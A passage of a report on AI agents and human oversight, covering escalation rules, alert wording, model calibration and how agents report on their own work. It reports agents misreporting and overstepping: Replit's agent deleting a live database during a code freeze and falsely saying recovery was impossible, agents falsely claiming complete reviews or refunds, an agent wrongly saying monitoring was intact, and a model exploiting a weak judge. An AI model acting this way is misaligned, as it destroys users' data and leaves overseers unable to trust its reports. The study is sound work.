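Many agent systems use simpler rules. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a standard way for AI agents to contact people. An agent asks for help if its confidence in its next step falls below a threshold, if the step is irreversible, or if it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed number of steps. It can ask for permission, a choice between options or missing information, and it pauses until it gets a reply. It can also send a notice that needs no reply and continue working.

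Fixed triggers are appealing because people can predict and check them. An agent about to delete a database should ask for permission however long the queue is. The confidence trigger is less suitable for a crisis because it does not depend on how many other agents are asking. In a blackout, it would fire in every uncertain car at once, as Waymo's confirmation rule did. The proposal includes a directory of who is available, busy or offline, which would help an agent find somebody else, but not if everyone is busy.

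Liang and colleagues demonstrate their proposal with one scenario, in which an engineer promptly answers an agent that is repairing a website's checkout service. They don't set a time limit for a reply or say what the agent should do if none comes.

### What to do when nobody answers

Every confirmation request needs a default action for the system to take if no answer arrives. Waymo's cars waited, but a car stopped in an intersection does harm while it waits. Waiting is a good default for an agent asking to delete a database, because the delay usually does little harm.

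Smith argues that a driverless car should reach a safe state while it waits for help. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 car must be able to do this without a person, but a level 3 car may rely on someone to take over. He says a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3.

The best default depends on how long the answer will take. Let *p* be the chance that crossing without confirmation causes an accident, *M* the harm from that accident, *h* the harm from blocking the road for a minute, and *T* the expected wait in minutes. Crossing does less harm than waiting when

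*p × M < h × T*

Suppose *M* is 1,000, *h* is 1 and *p* is 0.2 per cent, so the expected harm from crossing is 2. If an answer takes ten seconds, the harm from waiting is about 0.17 and the car should ask. If the queue is ten minutes long, the harm from waiting is 10 and the car should cross. A confirmation rule can therefore make sense for a small fleet with prompt answers but do harm once the company has thousands of cars. Waymo has acknowledged that it needed to adapt its rule to its current scale.

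If *p* is 5 per cent, the expected harm from crossing is 50, and the car should not cross even with a ten-minute queue. If the harm from pulling over is 5, that is better than either crossing or blocking the road. The time already spent waiting is no evidence that crossing is safe, so the lack of a reply should not make the car more likely to cross. It should compare its options again when it receives the length of the queue.

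The car must be able to carry out its default action without a connection, since it may have lost contact with the staff. It should state that default in its request, for example "I will pull over in one minute unless you tell me to cross". Staff can then help a car that has nowhere to pull over before answering that request.

### One report in place of many questions

When many cars send the same question, a system can combine them. In the earlier example, suppose that dark signals account for one of the eight requests in a normal minute and eight of the 15 in a minute of the blackout. If staff deal with all the questions about dark signals through a single report, seven requests a minute remain. Staff can answer ten, so no queue forms.

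The system first has to recognise that the questions share a cause. It could alert staff whenever eight requests about dark signals arrive within a minute. If such requests normally came at random, averaging one a minute, this would cause a false alert about once every two months. Real requests come in clusters, so false alerts would be more common, but even one a week would take little staff time. During the blackout on 20 December, the alert would probably have triggered within a minute or two. Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend its service.

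A useful report would show staff how many cars are affected, where they are, when the problem began and what the cars will do if nobody answers. It should list separately any car that is blocking an emergency vehicle, so that staff do not miss the most urgent case. With Waymo's new alert and its marking of blackout regions, one decision by staff can likewise replace many confirmations.

A shared answer can also spread a mistake to every car that receives it. Staff can confirm that a district has no power, but not that every intersection in it is safe to cross, so each car still has to look for pedestrians, crossing vehicles and police officers directing traffic. The district's outage marking should expire unless somebody renews it, because power returns to some streets before others, and a car that treats a working red light as a dark signal could drive into cross traffic.

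## Experiments on how to word an uncertain alert

A system that describes every problem in full in its spoken alerts may still be describing the first when the third begins. A shorter alert leaves time for the next, provided the operator can fill in the missing words. If the information is also uncertain, the system needs a way to indicate this without taking more of the operator's time.

### The drone experiment

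*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested shorter alerts on 114 people recruited online. Each participant watched 24 changing numbers showing the battery, altitude, wind speed, rotor status, distance and no-fly-zone status of four delivery drones. They had to click any number that crossed a danger limit. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so they could notice a problem only by reading the number or understanding a spoken alert. Each of the 20 scenes lasted about 17 seconds and usually contained three or four problems. A briefing before each scene covered either 75 or 30 per cent of the problems to come.

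Participants worked with one of two voice assistants, which had about the same speaking time, too little to cover every problem. For 56 participants, the assistant announced problems in full and in the order they arose, for example "drone 3, battery low". Once its speaking time ran out, it could only beep. The other 58 had a planner that chose which problems to mention and when. It also took the briefing into account, so if the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner might say only "battery low".

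The planner builds on a theory of conversation in which a speaker predicts how the listener will interpret each possible message. In simplified form,

*value of a message = log(chance that the listener understands it) − cost of saying it*

Suppose the briefing makes drone 3 nine times as likely to have a low battery as each of the other three drones. A briefed listener who hears "battery low" then has a 75 per cent chance of picking the right drone, and an unbriefed listener has 25 per cent. In the experiment, a short alert lasted 1.7 seconds on average and a full one 2.8. If each second of speech costs 0.5, the values are:

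| | "Battery low" | "Drone 3, battery low" |
|---|---|---|
| Briefed listener | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Unbriefed listener | −2.2 | −1.4 |

The higher value wins, so the briefed listener should get the short alert and the unbriefed listener the full one.

Participants did better with the planner, mainly when the briefing had told them little.

| | Every problem in full | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
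| After a briefing on 75% of problems | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| After a briefing on 30% of problems | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Scenes in which participants called the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

After the sparse briefings, they also found problems about 0.55 seconds sooner. After the fuller ones, the differences in detection and speed were small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of mental demand and frustration were 0.22 and 0.25 standard deviations lower with the planner, but these differences could also be due to chance. The groups were too small to show that the workload was equal.

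The short alerts were almost as clear as the full ones. Participants found a problem the alert referred to after 95.3 per cent of short alerts and 97.9 per cent of full ones. They took 0.62 seconds longer to respond after a short alert ended than after a full one did, but the alert itself was 1.15 seconds shorter, so they still responded about half a second sooner.

Brevity may not be the main reason for the planner's success. Over the 20 scenes it gave 49 messages, only nine more than the assistant that named everything in full, but it announced 94 per cent of the problems that the briefings had left out, compared with the other assistant's 38 per cent. The other assistant had run out of speaking time by the late stages of a scene, so it announced none of the problems that arose then. Participants using it caught 47 per cent of those late problems, compared with 89 per cent with the planner.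 Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of shorter wording from the effects of selection and timing. Testing a third assistant that skipped the problems in the briefing and named the rest in full would have helped to separate them.

The planner did not make participants better at reporting, after each scene, which numbers had been critical. One participant said they forgot each problem as the next came up. Operators who hand over to another shift would therefore still need a written record, even if they handled the alerts well.

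### When the assistant misjudges the operator

The planner's information about the briefings was always correct, so the experiment did not test what happens if the assistant is wrong about what the operator knows. Das and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of that information in a later study.

In the battery example, a planner that treats an unbriefed listener as briefed sends "battery low" to somebody with a 25 per cent chance of picking the right drone. Participants' first click in the experiment was correct 93 per cent of the time, whereas somebody going by the words alone would have been correct 29 per cent of the time, which gives a sense of how much the short alerts relied on the listener. An operator without the briefing could still search the screen, but might act on the wrong drone.

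Suppose a short alert saves half a second if the operator knows the missing detail, but adds two seconds of searching if not. It saves time on average only if the assistant is more than 80 per cent sure that the operator knows. Acting on the wrong equipment can do far more harm than a two-second delay, so the required certainty would often be higher. An alert that left out the tank's number would have relied on knowledge that the supervisors at Buncefield seem to have lacked.

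A real assistant would have to infer what the operator has noticed and remembered. A cautious design would shorten an alert only if the operator had recently acknowledged the same problem, and would always show the full name on the screen. Even people who know enough to fill in the gaps can dislike having to do it. One participant complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down".

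### Words, numbers and ranges

Familiar words for probability mean different things to different people. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that research has also found considerable differences in how readers interpret "likely" and "unlikely". If a procedure calls for a shutdown at a 70 per cent chance of a leak, an operator who reads "likely" as 60 per cent will keep the plant running and one who reads it as 85 per cent will shut it down.

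Giving people a probability can improve their decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if ice formed. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature, and some also saw a probability of freezing, advice on whether to salt, or both.

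People who saw the probability trusted the forecast more, and they salted the roads more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not. When forecasts became less accurate, people grew reluctant to act, but less so if they saw probabilities. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with a probability produced the best ones.

The manager needs to know the chance of ice, which a temperature forecast leaves out. If salting costs $1,000 and the penalty is $6,000, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice exceeds one in six, or about 17 per cent. A forecast of 1°C could go with a 10 per cent chance of ice or a 30 per cent chance. Forecasts that give the chance of ice may not help everyone equally, and Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, set out to study which people can use them.

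Organisations often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a number, such as the UK's unemployment total, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.52 for the number alone and 4.31 for the number with a range, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 3.51 when the text said that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". Over four experiments combined, trust in the number fell by 0.55 standard deviations with the verbal statement and by 0.15 with the range. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 with the statement and hardly changed with the range.

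The range set limits and the statement did not, so vagueness, rather than the use of words, may be what reduces trust. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as less certain. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, readers did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. An operator could judge a range of 3.5 to 4.5 metres more easily if the alert also gave the level at which the tank overflows, 4.2 metres.

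The last experiment used a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers. Those who saw a range beside the unemployment rate noticed the uncertainty, and their trust did not fall significantly. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, found much the same for Covid-19 statistics in an international survey of 10,519 people. But trust is a poor measure of a good alert, because an operator may be right to trust a doubtful reading less. The readers in these studies also had no decision to make.

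### How people read a language model's confidence

Language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

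| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a clear difference; the effect of the impersonal ones could be due to chance. The hedges appeared at random, so they did not show which answers were wrong. People who saw the first-person hedges did about as well on the answers without a hedge (73.6 per cent) as on those with one (75.7 per cent), which suggests that they became more sceptical of the AI in general. That scepticism helps when the AI is wrong half the time, but it could lead people to reject good answers from an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time.

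Models of that period seldom expressed uncertainty unless asked to. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that when models were prompted to state their confidence, an average of 47 per cent of their confident answers were wrong. The people whose preferences helped to train such models tended to rate text lower when it expressed uncertainty, which may have taught the models not to express it.

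A model's internal calculations can be a better guide to its accuracy than its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this difference. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from three models, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and compared these judgements with the probability the model had assigned to the answer.

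The participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

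Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording, beginning explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In an analysis of only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged the model's answers more accurately. But they did not answer the multiple-choice questions any better, because they usually knew too little to replace a doubtful answer. An operator is in the same position if an alert marks a reading as uncertain and there is no second instrument to check. The models tested are long out of date, but the effect of longer explanations comes from the reader and may well persist with newer models.

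### Calibration in 2026

Users of commercial models often can't see the internal probabilities, so designers may simply ask a model how sure it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested this with 15 leading models and 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

*(stated probability − outcome)²*

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer given at 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Somebody who guesses among four options and honestly states 25 per cent averages 0.1875.

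Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newer models, so newer models are not necessarily well calibrated.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, worse than the honest guesser. Some newer models are better at avoiding false answers, but that doesn't show that they are well calibrated. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that figure from a November test of factual questions by the firm Artificial Analysis.

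Calibration is much worse when models carry out tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 per cent chance of success but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents using GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five sets of tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the tasks and the method. Small models may give no useful signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually state close to maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong.

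Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but perhaps not in the situations where an operator most needs it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions like those in the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. On other subjects, it followed how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that makes the same mistake every time would report high confidence in it. Emergencies are rare and often unusual, so they are likely to fall outside the training data.

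Basing the number in an alert on the system's record is safer than using the model's own confidence score. If 60 of the last 100 alerts with a score of 90 per cent proved right, the operator should see 60 per cent. This method needs a lot of data. If the record contains only 20 such alerts and 12 were right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 39 to 78 per cent. Designers of systems for rare emergencies would have to add results from simulations and drills, which may not resemble the real event.

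### Whether hedging slows people down

A hedge takes time to say and to think about, and an operator who hears doubt may wait for certainty. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people in the impersonal-hedge group spent 2.23 minutes on a question when the AI's answer was hedged and 1.84 minutes when it was not. The extra 23 seconds is longer than many people get between an earthquake alert and the shaking. The difference for first-person hedges was about half as large and could be due to chance, but those hedges made people less willing to use the system again. Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on house prices, in which a display of uncertainty forced people to slow down and think analytically.

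The hedges did not slow people down overall. They took an average of 2.13 minutes per question without hedges, 2.10 with first-person hedges and 2.03 with impersonal ones. People seem to have shifted their effort towards the doubtful answers. With first-person hedges, they searched the internet for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of unhedged ones. In the road-salting experiments, giving people probabilities made them more willing to act when action was worthwhile.

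Neither side has evidence from trained operators in an emergency. The medical questions and the salting decisions involved no rush, while the drone alerts were urgent but never expressed doubt. The salting results suggest pairing any statement of doubt with a recommended action, so that the operator has something to do besides wait. If the action is quick and harmless, such as getting under a desk, a spoken alert can leave out the probability, because the threshold for sending it already reflects the uncertainty. An operator who has ten minutes to decide whether to shut down a plant has time to read the probability.

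### A poor alert and a better one

Suppose an AI assistant monitors the cooling of a chemical vessel, and the main pump appears to have stopped. A poor alert might read:

> The cooling system is giving some unusual readings. One of the pumps could possibly have a problem, which might raise temperatures if it continues. Everything else appears to be working normally. I recommend investigating when you get a chance, and I'll update you if anything changes.

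A better one would be:

> 14:03. Vessel 4: start backup pump B now. Pump A has probably stopped (85 per cent; 34 of the last 40 alerts like this were right). Cooling flow fell from 40 to 3 litres a second at 14:02, and the vessel has warmed from 80°C to 84°C since then. At this rate it will reach its 120°C limit at 14:12. No sensor shows whether pump B's outlet valve is open, so check it by hand. Next update: 14:04.

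The second alert is slightly longer, but the operator can act after reading its first line. The table gives the reason for each change and whether that reason is based on an experiment or on inference.

| Change | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Start backup pump B now" replaces "investigating when you get a chance" | Advice with a probability led to the best decisions in Joslyn and LeClerc's experiments | Tested, without time pressure |
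| "85 per cent" replaces "could possibly" | Readers interpret words differently, and numbers improved the salting decisions | Tested, without time pressure |
| "34 of the last 40" | A model's own statement of confidence is often too high | Inferred |
| "Vessel 4" and "pump A" replace "one of the pumps" | Participants in the drone experiment understood full names slightly more often, and the assistant can't be sure what the operator knows | Tested, but only with correct assumptions about the listener |
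| Flow and temperature replace "unusual readings" | The operator can compare them with other instruments | Inferred |
| The limit of 120°C and the time of 14:12 | A number means little without something to compare it with, and the operator needs to know how long is left | Inferred |
| The time of the alert and of the drop in flow | The operator can judge the age of the information | Inferred for people; tested on AI agents |
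| The missing valve sensor | The operator knows what to check by hand | Inferred |
| No "everything else appears to be operating normally" | Extra text raised Steyvers and colleagues' participants' confidence without improving their judgement | Tested for length, not for reassurance |
| "Next update: 14:04" replaces "I'll keep you updated" | If no update arrives, the operator knows that something is wrong with the monitoring | Inferred |

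The times matter especially if a language model writes the alert. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Software should therefore copy the times and readings from the sensor records, and the model should write only the words around them.

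Nobody has tested the whole message, and elements that help separately might be too much together. The better alert would take about half a minute to read aloud at a normal pace. A spoken version could stop after "Vessel 4: start backup pump B now. Pump A has probably stopped", with the rest on the screen. The advice should come first, because participants in the drone experiment responded to more than a quarter of the alerts before the voice had finished.

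The right wording may also differ between workplaces. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…" but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises testing them with the system's users. For the cooling alert, this would mean giving crews different versions in a simulator and measuring how soon they start the right pump, how often they start one needlessly, and whether they check the valve.

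## Language-model agents that report on their own work

The assistant in the cooling example reports on a pump that other equipment runs, but many language-model agents report on their own work. The same model issues a command, reads the result and writes the status report, so one error can affect all three.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clear a test database, but the agent connects to the live one by mistake and deletes its records. To check its work, the agent looks in the same database, finds it empty and concludes that the deletion worked. It then reports that the test data is gone and the live data is untouched. The agent did check, but it repeated its original mistake when it did, and the programmer has no reason to suspect the report is wrong.

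A separate check catches more errors than an agent's check of its own work because it is less likely to share the agent's mistake. Suppose an agent gets one task in 50 wrong. A separate program that catches nine errors in ten would leave one task in 500 wrong and unnoticed. If the agent checks its own work instead, repeats its original misunderstanding for eight errors in ten, and catches nine in ten of the rest, about one task in 61 would be wrong and unnoticed.

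### Mistakes, guesses and false statements

A report such as "the backup is complete" can be wrong for different reasons. The agent's record of its commands and their results often shows which reason applies.

| | What the record contains | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A check that gave a misleading result | The backup program reported success, but the saved file is damaged | A better check, such as a trial restore |
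| Unsupported guess | No check | The agent never looked at the backup | Checking, or saying that it is an assumption |
| False statement | Evidence against the report | The backup program reported an error | Comparing the report with the record |

An unsupported guess often turns out to be right, so people may not notice that the agent never checked.

A false statement is a lie only if the model recognises that it is false. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, describes a case that comes close to a lie. An agent had to cancel some login credentials, and the job required independent verification before the agent could mark it complete. When its tools failed, the agent correctly noted that it could not reach the system, did not know whether the credentials still worked, and had not completed the verification. It still reported success, as its instructions had urged.

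In another case, an agent overstated its progress when it faced a penalty for admitting that its code was unfinished. With neutral instructions, it reported truthfully that it had not delivered the work. Operators in a crisis may create similar pressure without meaning to, for example by demanding confirmation within five minutes that a fault is fixed.

*MCAIR* (2026) classifies a final report as unfaithful if it claims that the agent completed the task as required and the work does not support that claim, whatever the model's motives. For example, an agent reports unfaithfully if it cannot open a required file, uses another source without saying so and reports success. An agent that admits it failed has reported faithfully.

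In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had wrongly told its user that monitoring was still in place, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. During a code freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change anything, it deleted the application's live database.

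Lemkin asked about recovering the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had told him its rollback feature did not support databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version. He then found that the rollback worked. The Stack quotes a description of the feature that says a rollback also reverses database changes.

According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's engineers would need to fix different things depending on whether the agent had read the description and still given a false answer, or had guessed without looking. In both cases, a user who believed the answer would have given up on data that was still recoverable.

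The possible loss from giving up was large compared with the effort of trying. Suppose an agent is right 95 per cent of the time when it says that recovery is impossible. If trying a rollback takes ten minutes and rebuilding the data would take 100 hours, trying saves about five hours on average. A failed restore can overwrite whatever data is left, so the user should copy the remaining data first.

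According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote afterwards that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong. The model wrote them in reply to Lemkin's questions, just as it had written the wrong answer about recovery, and the loss it rated at 95 proved reversible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases, where an agent can experiment, from production databases. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a planning mode that lets users discuss changes without risking their code. NDTV adds that Masad pointed to a one-click restore from backups, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

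Separate databases make it less likely that a mistaken command will destroy live data, but they do not make an agent's reports more accurate. The one-click restore helps more with inaccurate reports, because a user who is told that recovery is impossible can test that claim without relying on the agent.

### How often agents misreport their work

The Replit case is a single incident, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured the problem on ordinary jobs. They asked agents using 12 models to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review. The jobs included auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model could handle all the files in a job at once, and nobody pressed the agents to hide anything.

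A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs. The table shows what they reported in those runs, for four of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | Reviews left incomplete | Agent admitted the gap | Agent did not mention it | Agent claimed a complete review |
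|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues count a review as misleading if it either doesn't mention a gap or falsely claims to be complete, and 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews were misleading by this definition. These are different problems for an operator. If Grok-4.6 doesn't mention a gap, the operator has at least not received a false answer yet and can still ask which files it skipped.

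An agent's claim to have covered every file was therefore weak evidence that it had. Agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if they claimed full coverage in all 366 complete runs, only 47 per cent of such claims were true. Agents that made false claims missed the researchers' planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

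An agent may delegate part of a job to subagents that report back to it, which adds another stage at which a report can go wrong. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate, the agents covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

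These were unhurried file reviews, so the percentages don't show how often an agent would misreport a failed pump. Evidence from real use is less precise. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which about 23 per cent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports.

Customer-service agents make similar claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied these claims in simulated conversations. An agent might, for example, tell a customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of their failures on airline tasks and 47 per cent on retail tasks, but only 3 per cent on telecoms tasks.

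In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could independently check whether the agent had fixed the problem. A customer whose phone still has no connection will not accept that the agent has fixed it, so the conversation is unlikely to end with a false claim. This supports the case for independent checks, but other differences between the telecoms tasks and the rest may also have affected the result. Advani calls for tests in more settings of this kind.

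Advani gave transcripts of agents' work to five AI judges, using various instructions. Even the best setup rated a real success above a false one only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Confident phrases in the agent's closing message raised the judges' ratings whether or not the work had succeeded. A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany false success reached 83 per cent on tasks it had not seen.

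The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The kind of evidence a judge gets also matters. Smyth and colleagues gave their AI judge a list, computed from the agent's record, of the files the agent had and had not covered, so the judge only had to compare the report with the list.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to get more accurate reports from the model itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which learned to write a separate account of its own conduct. It works as follows:

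1. The model answers a request. During training, it receives a reward based on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.
3. A second system scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a fault.

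In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the first sentence, marked 12, has 11 words. In its confession, the model acknowledged that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4 per cent of all answers, on average. The share of violations that it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model broke them in half of the tests, and 22 per cent if it did so in a fifth.

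OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge. The model increasingly exploited the judge's weaknesses, so its answers scored better but became less accurate. Its confessions became more honest, even though an equally weak judge scored them. OpenAI explains this by assuming that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince a judge. The experiments were also small.

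Even an honest confession can include only the errors that the model recognises. OpenAI found that almost all the missing confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors the model did not realise it had made. The agent that cleared the wrong database would have known of no error to confess. If Replit's agent believed that a rollback was impossible, an honest confession would have repeated that belief.

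Confessions might work better for the false claims in the file reviews, because the agent's record already contained the evidence against them. But they would still come after the answer, and an operator with two minutes to act would need the confession with the status report. OpenAI also presents the method as a way to expose bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

### What the rules ask

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that organises the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

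*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and describes a new principle on human oversight. The principle has the highest of five levels of authority, so no developer or user can override it. The model must cooperate with authorised people who monitor, correct or stop it, and must not hide or falsify relevant information. If it notices signs of dangerous or concealed behaviour, it should raise them through proper channels. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that these signs include evidence of compromised oversight.

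Oversight here means people's ability to watch the AI, and the oversight principle is mainly about control of the AI. An agent supervising a petrol tank could also lose its own view of the tank if a gauge sticks or a connection drops. The Spec's general honesty requirement covers that loss.

The revision also requires the model to distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them, and not to make unsupported statements about what it has saved, deleted or forgotten. These rules concern context such as the model's memory of past conversations. If the second rule had applied to databases, it would have ruled out an unchecked claim that recovery was impossible.

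The principle that a model should limit and communicate the side effects of its actions used to have the highest level of authority, but users can now override it with explicit instructions. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged it to make no practical difference, given what users could already permit. He also criticises many of the revised document's new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give a model little help with difficult cases.

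*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec but acknowledges that they "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. It asks Claude to work as a conscientious professional would, which includes being honest about what it has and hasn't done, how confident it is, and any mistakes it has made. Claude should also volunteer information that a user would probably want. It should not undermine human oversight, and should report unsafe behaviour by itself or another AI to the people responsible, even if they have not asked. Reporting a failed sensor falls under the general duties to be honest and forthcoming.

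Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.

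Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Leaseurope. An AI system that helps keep a power grid safe could come under these rules, but a general coding agent like Replit's normally would not.

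| | Failures | Uncertainty | Lost monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model must be truthful about what it does and must not hide relevant information | The model must be truthful about it | The model should report compromised oversight of AI; general honesty covers failed instruments |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should be honest about unfinished work and mistakes | Claude should convey how confident it is | Claude should report unsafe AI behaviour; general honesty covers failed instruments |
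| Article 14 | People must be able to detect malfunctions; the system need not write a report | People must be able to interpret the output; the system need not state its confidence | Covered only by the duty to make monitoring and the detection of malfunctions possible |

The North American grid standard is narrower but more specific than any of these, since it requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. An inspector can test whether that notice arrives, which is much easier than testing whether a model will be honest in a situation nobody has tried.

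### Evidence that does not pass through the agent

An operator can check a status report only against evidence that the agent did not write. The agent's tools can provide some of this evidence by recording every command, its time and its result in a log that the agent has no permission to change. For a file review, software could use the log to show "31 of 40 files opened" beside the agent's summary. If the agent claims to have reviewed every file, the operator can see the conflict without reading the whole log.

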